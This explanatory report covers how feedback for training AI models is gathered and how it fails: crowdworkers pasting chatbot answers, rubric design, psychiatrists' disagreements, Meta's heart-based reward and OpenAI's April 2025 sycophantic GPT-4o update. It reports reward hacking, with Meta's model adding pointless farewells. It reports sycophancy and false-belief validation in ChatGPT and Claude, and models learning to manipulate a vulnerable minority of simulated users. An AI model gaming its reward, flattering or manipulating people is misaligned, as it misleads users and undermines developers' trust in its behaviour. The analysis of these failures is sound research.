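In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed people in the United States about drones and privacy, and recorded their copying and pasting. They counted someone as a suspected chatbot user if the person admitted using one, both copied questions and pasted in outside text, or pasted something for every written answer.

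| Data collected | Platform | Task | Sample | Suspected chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summaries | 46 texts | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summaries | 168 people | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | 5-minute survey | 50 people | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | 5-minute survey | 49 people | 83.7% |

The table can't show a trend, because the tasks and detection methods differ. The gap between the two platforms in 2025 is hard to dismiss, though, because the survey, pay and entry requirements were the same. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants, but none of those on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses. Some of them may have been working together, or may have been one person with several accounts.

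Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced estimated chatbot use, but it was still at least 27.5%. With copy and paste disabled, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Some of these workers may never have intended to answer the survey properly.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers in 2025 and 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed some written by AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed some, so less experienced researchers may have missed them. Six of the 44 kept the AI-written answers in their data and treated them like the rest.

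None of these studies measured comparisons, which are harder to check. A pasted paragraph leaves traces, but a click on answer A looks the same whether the rater read both answers, asked a chatbot or picked at random. In Xu and Malkin's study, only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, against 90.9% of the others, although current chatbots could answer it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. A rater comparing two answers could similarly pick one at random and have a chatbot write a convincing reason for the choice.

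No one has published a rate of chatbot use among contractors on the large commercial projects, but there is good evidence that they do use chatbots. Two of the three OpenAI contractors who described current projects to Cox said that people had lost their work for it, and one called it the quickest way to get thrown off a project. Mercor confirmed that its contracts forbid using chatbots and that it removes anyone it catches.

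Chatbot use is a problem even when the chatbot's choice is sensible, because developers collect raters' choices to learn something about what people want that isn't already in their models. A chatbot's choice can reflect only its own training. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Of the other 153 people, only one named a scientist, and many named a relative or a friend.

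### Spam on Scale AI's Google project

The most detailed account of spam on a commercial project concerns "Bulba Experts", which Scale AI ran to train Google's AI systems. *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024, which describe contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises the *Inc.* report.

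The project was meant for people with expertise, and clients sometimes required particular degrees. A former manager of the work queue said that nobody checked workers' degrees. The manager also said that Scale's allocation team once sent 800 spammers to the project, and that there weren't enough staff to track them all down. Former contractors said many spammers got paid anyway, and some who lost their accounts came back by disguising their location.

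As a countermeasure, Scale memos called for blocking or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have shut out honest workers along with dishonest ones. Scale also advised supervisors to use ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting AI-written text. OpenAI's current projects forbid reviewers to use such detectors because the tools are unreliable.

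A Scale spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery to customers. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Scale could have paid for a lot of spam and still removed most of it before delivering the data to Google. The documents are good evidence that spam entered the project. Nobody has published how much reached Google, so Landymore's suggestion that it might explain mistakes in Google's AI search summaries is a guess.

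### Would better pay improve the data?

Some workers blame poor data on their working conditions. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports *New Scientist*'s interviews with people who train AI models. One, under the pseudonym Alice, said that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts, instead of very low pay on projects that end without warning. Another, Carol, began using AI to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. Once she had started, it became easier to put everything through a chatbot.

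Carol's account plausibly explains how insecurity can lead to bad data, and strict checking may have made the problem worse. But she and Alice were explaining why they broke the rules, so they had an obvious reason to blame their employer.

Comparisons between groups give less support to the idea that low pay is the main cause. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour on both platforms and still found ten times as much suspected chatbot use on Mechanical Turk. Mercor has paid at least one Project Lily reviewer more than $50 an hour and still has to remove contractors for using AI, though not necessarily from that project. Higher pay can also attract more fraud if the vendor doesn't check who is applying, as the former contributors to Bulba Experts described.

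The evidence is stronger for the effect of how a buyer sets up the task. By randomly assigning people to conditions, Veselovsky and colleagues showed that their restrictions reduced chatbot use, but they did not vary pay. A vendor could test the effects of pay and time fairly cheaply by offering randomly chosen raters different rates or longer time limits for the same comparisons, then counting how many planted errors each group caught.

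## Do specialist raters give better feedback?

Specialists can catch factual mistakes that other raters miss, but they still disagree about what makes a good answer. Even a well-paid rater with plenty of time may approve a wrong answer if she doesn't know the subject. Suppose one answer gives a dangerous drug dose in clear, confident prose, and another gives the right dose in a clumsy paragraph. A rater without medical training may well prefer the first, and the reward model then learns to score confident prose highly whether or not it is correct.

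By early 2025, the limits of ordinary ratings had become a commercial worry. Chatbots trained on them sounded clever but were not reliable enough for much real work, according to 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, the Chinese version of a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine. Software can test a program but not a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their field looks like.

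### The marketplaces

Mercor, the vendor behind Project Lily, began in 2023 as a recruitment site that matched foreign engineers with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it changed its business to supply them. It hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. It has offered up to $45 an hour for a video editor, $150 for a poet and $250 for a dermatologist.

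Many of the figures about these marketplaces come from the companies themselves. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet reports that the company also claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but the rate may be low only because many people applied. In The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per person, or three hours' work at $45 an hour, so many contractors probably work part-time.

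Mercor's rivals include Surge AI, valued at $25 billion, and Turing, valued at $2.2 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Surge advertises lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, but we can't tell from that figure how many are working or in what subjects. One recent advertisement was for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

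Applicants to Mercor talk to an AI interviewer on video, and a small percentage also have to share their screens to show their work. A school social worker in Florida told El Cronista that the interviewer asked pointed questions about a family she had helped, much as her supervisors would (*La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*). Bianet reports that such interviewers also analyse filler words and speaking speed, which could favour fluent speakers over careful ones.

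xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, employs many of its raters directly and calls them AI tutors. In autumn 2025 it dismissed a number of them, many of them generalists, and then looked for specialists, according to Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*. In early 2026 it was hiring accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians. About four months after its merger with SpaceX, it paused that hiring too, at least partly because its personnel department couldn't keep up with the candidates. None of this tells us whether the specialists' data was better, because xAI has not published a comparison.

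### How a rubric produces a score

Many specialists now write rubrics instead of choosing between answers. Others write the ideal answer, explain each step that leads to it, or look for questions the model gets wrong. The social worker in Florida writes tasks based on invented cases, such as preparing the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan. Another team then reviews the model's answers.

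The usual rubric score is a weighted sum, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes as

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, c_k is one criterion in the rubric, and w_k is its weight. The function s scores the answer on that criterion. In the simplest case s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum adds up the points.

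Suppose a user writes: "My mother is 78 and takes warfarin. Her knee has been hot and swollen since she bumped it last night. Can she take ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. A doctor writes a rubric with four criteria, worth 10 points in all:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding | 4 | Yes | No | No |
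| Suggests paracetamol instead | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests rest and an ice pack | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **10** | **9** | **6** | **2** |

Answer A rightly scores higher than answer B, which never mentions the dangerous combination. But answer C, the most useful of the three, gets the lowest score. It explains that the knee may be bleeding inside, which can happen after a knock when someone takes warfarin, and that a doctor should see her today. The doctor who wrote the rubric treated the message as a question about painkillers and overlooked the swelling. Training on these scores would make answers like C less likely.

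A second doctor could correct this by adding a criterion worth 8 points for advising urgent care. Answer C would then score 10, one point more than A. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends including negative criteria, which deduct points for common or dangerous errors, and making each criterion clear enough for a non-specialist to check. This makes specialists affordable, because a doctor can write the rubric once and a cheaper rater or an AI grader can apply it to thousands of answers, though any mistake in the rubric then affects all of them.

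Adding up points also hides which criteria an answer met. In the example, an answer that warns about bleeding and suggests an ice pack scores 5, and so does one that suggests paracetamol and a call to the pharmacist but gives no warning. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness. Fixed points reflect how much a criterion should matter, but not how well it separates the model's current answers. If every answer already warns about bleeding, the 4 points for that warning no longer help to tell them apart. When the researchers trained a small model with a statistical method that accounts for this, its average score on four sets of tasks was 1.7 points higher than with a standard method.

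Even a good rubric may not teach the model what the specialist knows. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small model on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated yes/no criteria. The average score during training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while the model still failed some criteria about facts and content. A larger model might have done better, but the result is a reason to check the score on each criterion, since the total can rise mostly because of criteria that didn't require an expert.

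### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists agree when safety is at stake. They wrote messages from imaginary people with mental health problems. The problems ranged from mild to severe, and the messages from vague to direct. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 answers. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 without knowing which model had written each one. They had first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and discussing practice cases.

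Each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, for a total of 8,640 ratings. Two factors concerned harm and six concerned quality, including "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and said when the user needed professional help.

The researchers measured reliability mainly with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

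| Factor | Correlation, single rater | Correlation, average of three raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical help and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
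| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

A single psychiatrist's ratings were unreliable on every factor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings helped, but no factor reached the 0.60 required for "good" reliability. The negative alpha for boundaries means the psychiatrists agreed less than expected by chance, which can happen when one rater is consistently much stricter than another.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. For answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, their ratings differed from the average of the three by 0.598 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.461 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). That gap is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points. In their summary, the researchers write that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but in their table, answers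 that might reinforce hallucinations produced slightly more, at 0.602.

Much of the disagreement came from rater A's tendency to give higher ratings than rater C. A's ratings averaged 4.19 and C's averaged 3.64, and A gave the higher rating in 52% of their comparisons, while C did so in 15%. They differed most on boundaries, where C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

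In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a consistent approach. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and usually passed safe answers even if they offered limited help. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold answer could fail because it might drive someone away. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know, and gave a high mark for boundaries only if the answer told the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For the same mark, Rater A required only that the answer recommend professional help and not claim to be therapy.

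Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different, defensible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their ratings represents none of those philosophies. They doubt that more calibration would help, because it might only pressure the psychiatrists to conform.

The interviews support this explanation, but the rubric probably caused some of the disagreement. For boundaries, it described a 2 as both lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role. No score fitted an answer that had no disclaimer but stayed within its limits. If the researchers had split this into two yes/no criteria, A and C might have agreed on what each answer contained and disagreed only about how many points a disclaimer should earn. A developer could then have seen this difference in philosophy and chosen a weight openly.

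Jafari and colleagues also interpret the harm ratings in the opposite direction from the printed rubric, in which a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Rater C gave the highest average ratings for both severity (4.73) and likelihood of harm (4.78), and so apparently saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues instead take these ratings as evidence that C found the answers both more harmful and less helpful. If C used the printed scale, they are wrong to describe C's philosophy as uniformly strict.

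The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, and the researchers present it as proof that such disagreement can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed with themselves. They also rated answers individually instead of choosing between them. Choosing might have produced more agreement, because a rater's general strictness cancels out when the same person compares two answers.

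### Where doctors agree more

For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, doctors had the narrower task of deciding whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a particular criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 doctors using 34 criteria. Most cases had two judges, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The paper cites OpenAI's own range for agreement between doctors as 55% to 75%, which is lower than a 22.5% disagreement rate would suggest, so OpenAI presumably calculated it differently.

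These figures look far better than the psychiatrists' partly because yes/no judgements produce a lot of agreement by chance. HealthBench's physicians said "yes" 77% of the time. Two people who did that at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65% of cases. Agreement of 77.5% would be only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That is still higher than the psychiatrists' overall alpha of 0.147, though the two tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

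The source of the disagreement also differed. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's labels, meaning that few physicians were much stricter than the rest. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation, 81.8%, depended on neither the physician's general strictness nor the criterion. This share includes both differences of judgement about particular cases and mistakes, and the data can't separate the two.

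Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that raters disagreed, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. A likely reason, given by one of Jafari's psychiatrists, is that raters have to imagine who will read the answer and may imagine different people. A doctor who pictures a healthy 30-year-old and one who pictures a frail 80-year-old can rate the same answer differently without disagreeing about medicine. Developers can reduce this problem by including the reader's age, health and access to care in the prompt. This will probably help only a little, because these information gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

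Neither study measured how many factual errors specialists prevent, since no general raters judged the same answers. A doctor will almost certainly notice a dangerous dose more often than a layperson. But the psychiatrists' ratings for correctness also had low reliability (0.204). The rubric defined correctness partly by clinical experience and common sense, so these ratings didn't depend on facts alone, and in much of medicine facts are hard to separate from judgment.

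### Specialists in a hurry

Specialist knowledge doesn't help much if the rater has no time to use it. El Cronista describes a hospital doctor in San Francisco who works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and adds about 10 hours for Mercor on her days off. Bianet interviewed a communications expert whose project sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered requests for clarification.

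Time limits can also distort the records that managers use to set them. Mercor requires its contractors to install software that tracks their hours. In an article translated by 科技迷M, a television writer told the reporter that he switched the timer off while he read instructions because he was afraid of losing his project. If he exceeded the limit, he finished the task unpaid. A manager who saw only the recorded times would conclude that the limit was reasonable and might shorten it again.

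A retail specialist on another Mercor project had to write questions that a chatbot couldn't answer correctly. Her time for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her questions to make them fail, then had another chatbot make the wording sound more human. The client was paying for a retail professional's knowledge of what is hard in retail, but received questions that chatbots had helped to write. Checking her qualifications wouldn't have revealed this, because she was a retail specialist.

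## What happens when users' reactions become a reward?

A user signal is anything a user does that a developer reads as a judgement of an answer, such as clicking a thumbs-up, adding a heart or carrying on with the chat. Users give these signals for free, and they know why they asked the question. If a user asks for a better version of a letter, a contractor has to guess whether that means firmer or more polite, but the user can quickly tell whether the new version will do. Training on these signals has had mixed results. When Meta trained a model to earn more hearts, the model began saying goodbye for no reason. After OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to ChatGPT's training, it had to withdraw a version that flattered people.

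### From a click to a score

The developer first logs each answer, the conversation before it and what the user did next. Each record has a label s, which is 1 if the user gave the reaction and 0 if not. The developer then trains a classifier, a model that estimates how likely the reaction is. The classifier gives answer y to prompt x a number u(x, y), and the sigmoid function, σ, turns that number into a probability:

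P(reaction) = σ( u(x, y) )

Training adjusts the classifier to make the following loss small, averaged over all records:

loss = −[ s · log σ(u) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u)) ]

When a user gave a heart, the record adds 0.11 to the loss if the classifier had predicted a 90% chance of a heart, and 2.30 if it had predicted a 10% chance.

In the simplest version, the developer then adds the estimated probability to the other rewards, each with its own weight w:

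R = w_H · helpfulness + w_S · safety + w_U · P(reaction)

A label of 0 is weak evidence that a user disliked an answer, because most people who like an answer move on without reacting. Each record also contains only one answer, so a reaction may reflect the subject of the prompt rather than the quality of the answer. For example, someone who gives a heart to a poem about her dog may like the poem or just the dog. In a comparison, both answers respond to the same prompt, so the rater's preference must come from the answers or from carelessness.

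In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters that users react to a single answer instead of comparing two. They took Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the other 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting raters' choices than one trained on full pairs. This is encouraging, but the labels still came from paid raters who had seen both answers, so the test doesn't show what happens when labels depend on a user's mood or on which users choose to give feedback.

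### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. Han and colleagues at Meta chose hearts as a reward partly because they correlated with retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after the first day. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

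The team allowed for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but these are still correlations. Someone who likes the chatbot from the start will probably give hearts and come back, regardless of the model's replies. So a model that attracts more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

To train the classifier, the team collected 1 million examples and made sure that 100,000 had hearts, far more than the natural share. Each example included up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. In tests on later conversations, the classifier scored a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

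The team then used the classifier to predict how different models would do. Ten versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the team compared the classifier's average score for each version with the change in hearts when Meta had tested that version on real users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to attract hearts, so the result supports using the classifier to compare ordinary models. It is weaker evidence that the classifier works for a model trained for thousands of steps to score highly on it.

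For that experiment, the team trained three versions of Llama 3, Meta's language model. The reward for each version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. At each step the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training moved it towards the answer with the highest score. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

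| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may write many.

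Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, but the gaps between scores are more informative. By the usual formula for comparisons, a gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. So the version with the higher heart weight was noticeably but not dramatically less helpful. The paper's summary is too generous in saying that the models gained hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", since safety violations rose by about an eighth in both versions.

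One reason for the safety problem is that people seldom reward a refusal. A man who asks for help reading his wife's messages won't react with a heart when the chatbot declines, so the classifier gave low scores to some appropriate refusals. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team left them in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

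#### Cheerfulness and farewells

The answers changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

However, changing the tone may do harm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth increased wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on the original prompts, and by about 11 when the prompt also included one of the user's beliefs. That study did not use hearts, and Meta's increase in cheerfulness may have been milder. But Meta's published results for the three versions include no measure of factual accuracy, so accuracy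 could have fallen there too without the table showing it.

The farewells arose because Meta's users often give a heart to the last message of a chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one high-scoring reply, the model answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the higher weight could also get stuck repeating "Bye! Take care" to someone typing gibberish.

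This is reward hacking, and it happens because the classifier doesn't distinguish cause from effect. A satisfied user is more likely to end the chat politely and to leave a heart, but saying goodbye doesn't make the user satisfied. Meta may have made the problem worse by using separate sets of prompts for helpfulness, safety and hearts, so no helpfulness score counted against a pointless farewell on the hearts prompts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

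### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI, the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The company then ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one, and those who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the pre-release checks.

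Staff also tried the model by hand. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. The company had to choose between these impressions and its favourable numbers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

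Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give the testers more credit in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Employees called this version HH. It stood out in A/B tests because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told the company that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team did so before the launch, the testers' warning was much more specific than OpenAI's post suggests.

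OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users quickly complained about absurd flattery. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Worse, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

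#### How much did the thumbs signal matter?

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, when combined, may have made the model sycophantic. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, so the new signal likely amplified the shift. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

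OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries give an even firmer account, in which OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI hasn't published a test in which it retrained the model with only the thumbs signal removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

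The reward that OpenAI added in April probably wasn't the whole cause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored. Flattery in March can't have come from the April reward, but it might have come from an earlier use of thumbs feedback, which OpenAI described in its first statement as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

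*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) makes a broader case against blaming users for sycophancy. It tracks sycophancy through every saved training stage of several models whose training process is fully public, and finds that it appears mainly during pretraining and imitation, before any training on preferences. ChatGPT's training isn't public, and a reward from live clicks may act differently from the annotated pairs of answers developers usually use. Still, the result makes it unlikely that ignoring the thumbs-up button would be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

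Lambert infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict clicks on single answers, much as Meta did with hearts, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He writes that training on several rewards at once always optimizes the simplest one. Lambert is an outsider, but his account fits OpenAI's remark that the main signal was weakened. Agreeing with people is easier than being right, so a small reward for agreement can have a larger effect than its weight suggests.

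Some respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. Lambert disagrees and calls it a simple error of training and measurement. He had talked to people who shape models' behaviour at leading companies, and they weren't thinking about user retention. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Both accounts can be true, because a company that picks the version that brings people back can end up with a flattering model even if nobody training it wanted flattery.

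Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told all staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

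### Using reactions only to rank answers

Nie and colleagues, the team behind Meta's AI characters, were more cautious. They trained classifiers to predict several signals, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and continuing agreed closely with the reward model trained on raters' choices. But they judged the classifiers unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

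Users often give the thumbs-up to a character's final answer rather than to the useful question that came before it. A classifier trained on their clicks therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when characters are thanking them or wishing them good night, so the classifier learns to score flattery highly. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Nearly the same habit among users produced the farewells in Meta's heart experiment.

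The share of positive reactions also differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. A classifier can therefore predict many reactions by recognising the activity, without assessing the answer's quality. It can also predict reactions from the user's mood, since someone who has enjoyed the last five messages may well react positively to the sixth regardless of its content.

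The activity and mood of a conversation may distort training less directly than the timing of clicks does. If the classifier adds the same amount to every possible reply in a romantic role-play, the ranking of those replies doesn't change. But the added points make the classifier look better than it is. Some of the 85% accuracy of Meta's heart classifier could come from recognising cheerful conversations, which doesn't help choose a reply.

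Nie and colleagues limit the use of reactions because of these biases and the failure of version 12. That version did well with the reward model, but it led people to chat less and used far too many emojis. Its failure is weaker evidence against user signals than it may seem, because the team's main reward came from the choices of trained raters. It shows that developers can optimise too hard for a reward, whoever supplied the judgements.

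The team kept two signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, and used them only to help rank candidate answers. For each prompt, a model writes several candidates and the reward model scores them. Predicted user reactions add to these scores. If the best candidate passes a threshold, it becomes one of the examples that the next version imitates.

Ranking candidate answers once for each new version of the model is safer, mainly because the process repeats less often. Meta's heart experiment also picked the best of four answers, but it did so for about 10,000 steps, and the model that wrote the answers kept changing in response. A slight preference for "bye" could grow at every step. With one ranking per version, the preference has fewer chances to grow, and staff can inspect the chosen answers before training on them.

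Users' behaviour still influenced the characters, because Meta tried every new version on real users for a week and judged it by how many people used it and how much they used it. Choosing between finished versions is a much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, but HH reached the public through this kind of choice.

### Can users judge what is good for them?

The best argument for user signals is that everyone else has to guess what users want. Han and colleagues point out that paid raters follow rules written by researchers, while users have their own goals and values. Real conversations can also reveal faults that a developer's own tests may miss. When people wrote to Meta's characters in Hindi, the model sometimes answered in English, and Nie and colleagues used failures from real chats to correct this. Users' complaints also helped to end ChatGPT's flattery within days, however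 much their clicks had contributed to it.

Negative reactions are probably more useful than positive ones. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and staff can look for the fault without turning the click into a reward. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, and Lambert has long wondered who regularly clicks it.

Users know what they wanted but often can't tell whether they got it. Someone who asks how much paracetamol a child can take doesn't know the answer, so a confident wrong answer may please her as much as a right one. She also rates the answer before she has seen what happens when she follows it. Paid raters can also favor confident wrong answers and reward agreement, but a developer can tell them to check the dose.

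The best evidence from real conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million chats with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to judgements and actions that didn't fit their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand chats were severe cases. In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

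This doesn't prove that people like being misled, because users choose which answers to rate, and personal conversations may attract more approval whatever the chatbot says. But Sharma and colleagues found a few cases where the harm had already happened. Some people had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Others had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending a relationship. Most of this second group still held the belief, so they would have had no reason to click thumbs-down.

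Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the reactions of simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Because the users were simulated and the models are now old, we can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in real products. But an A/B test could miss this behavior, since 98% of the users would have noticed nothing wrong.

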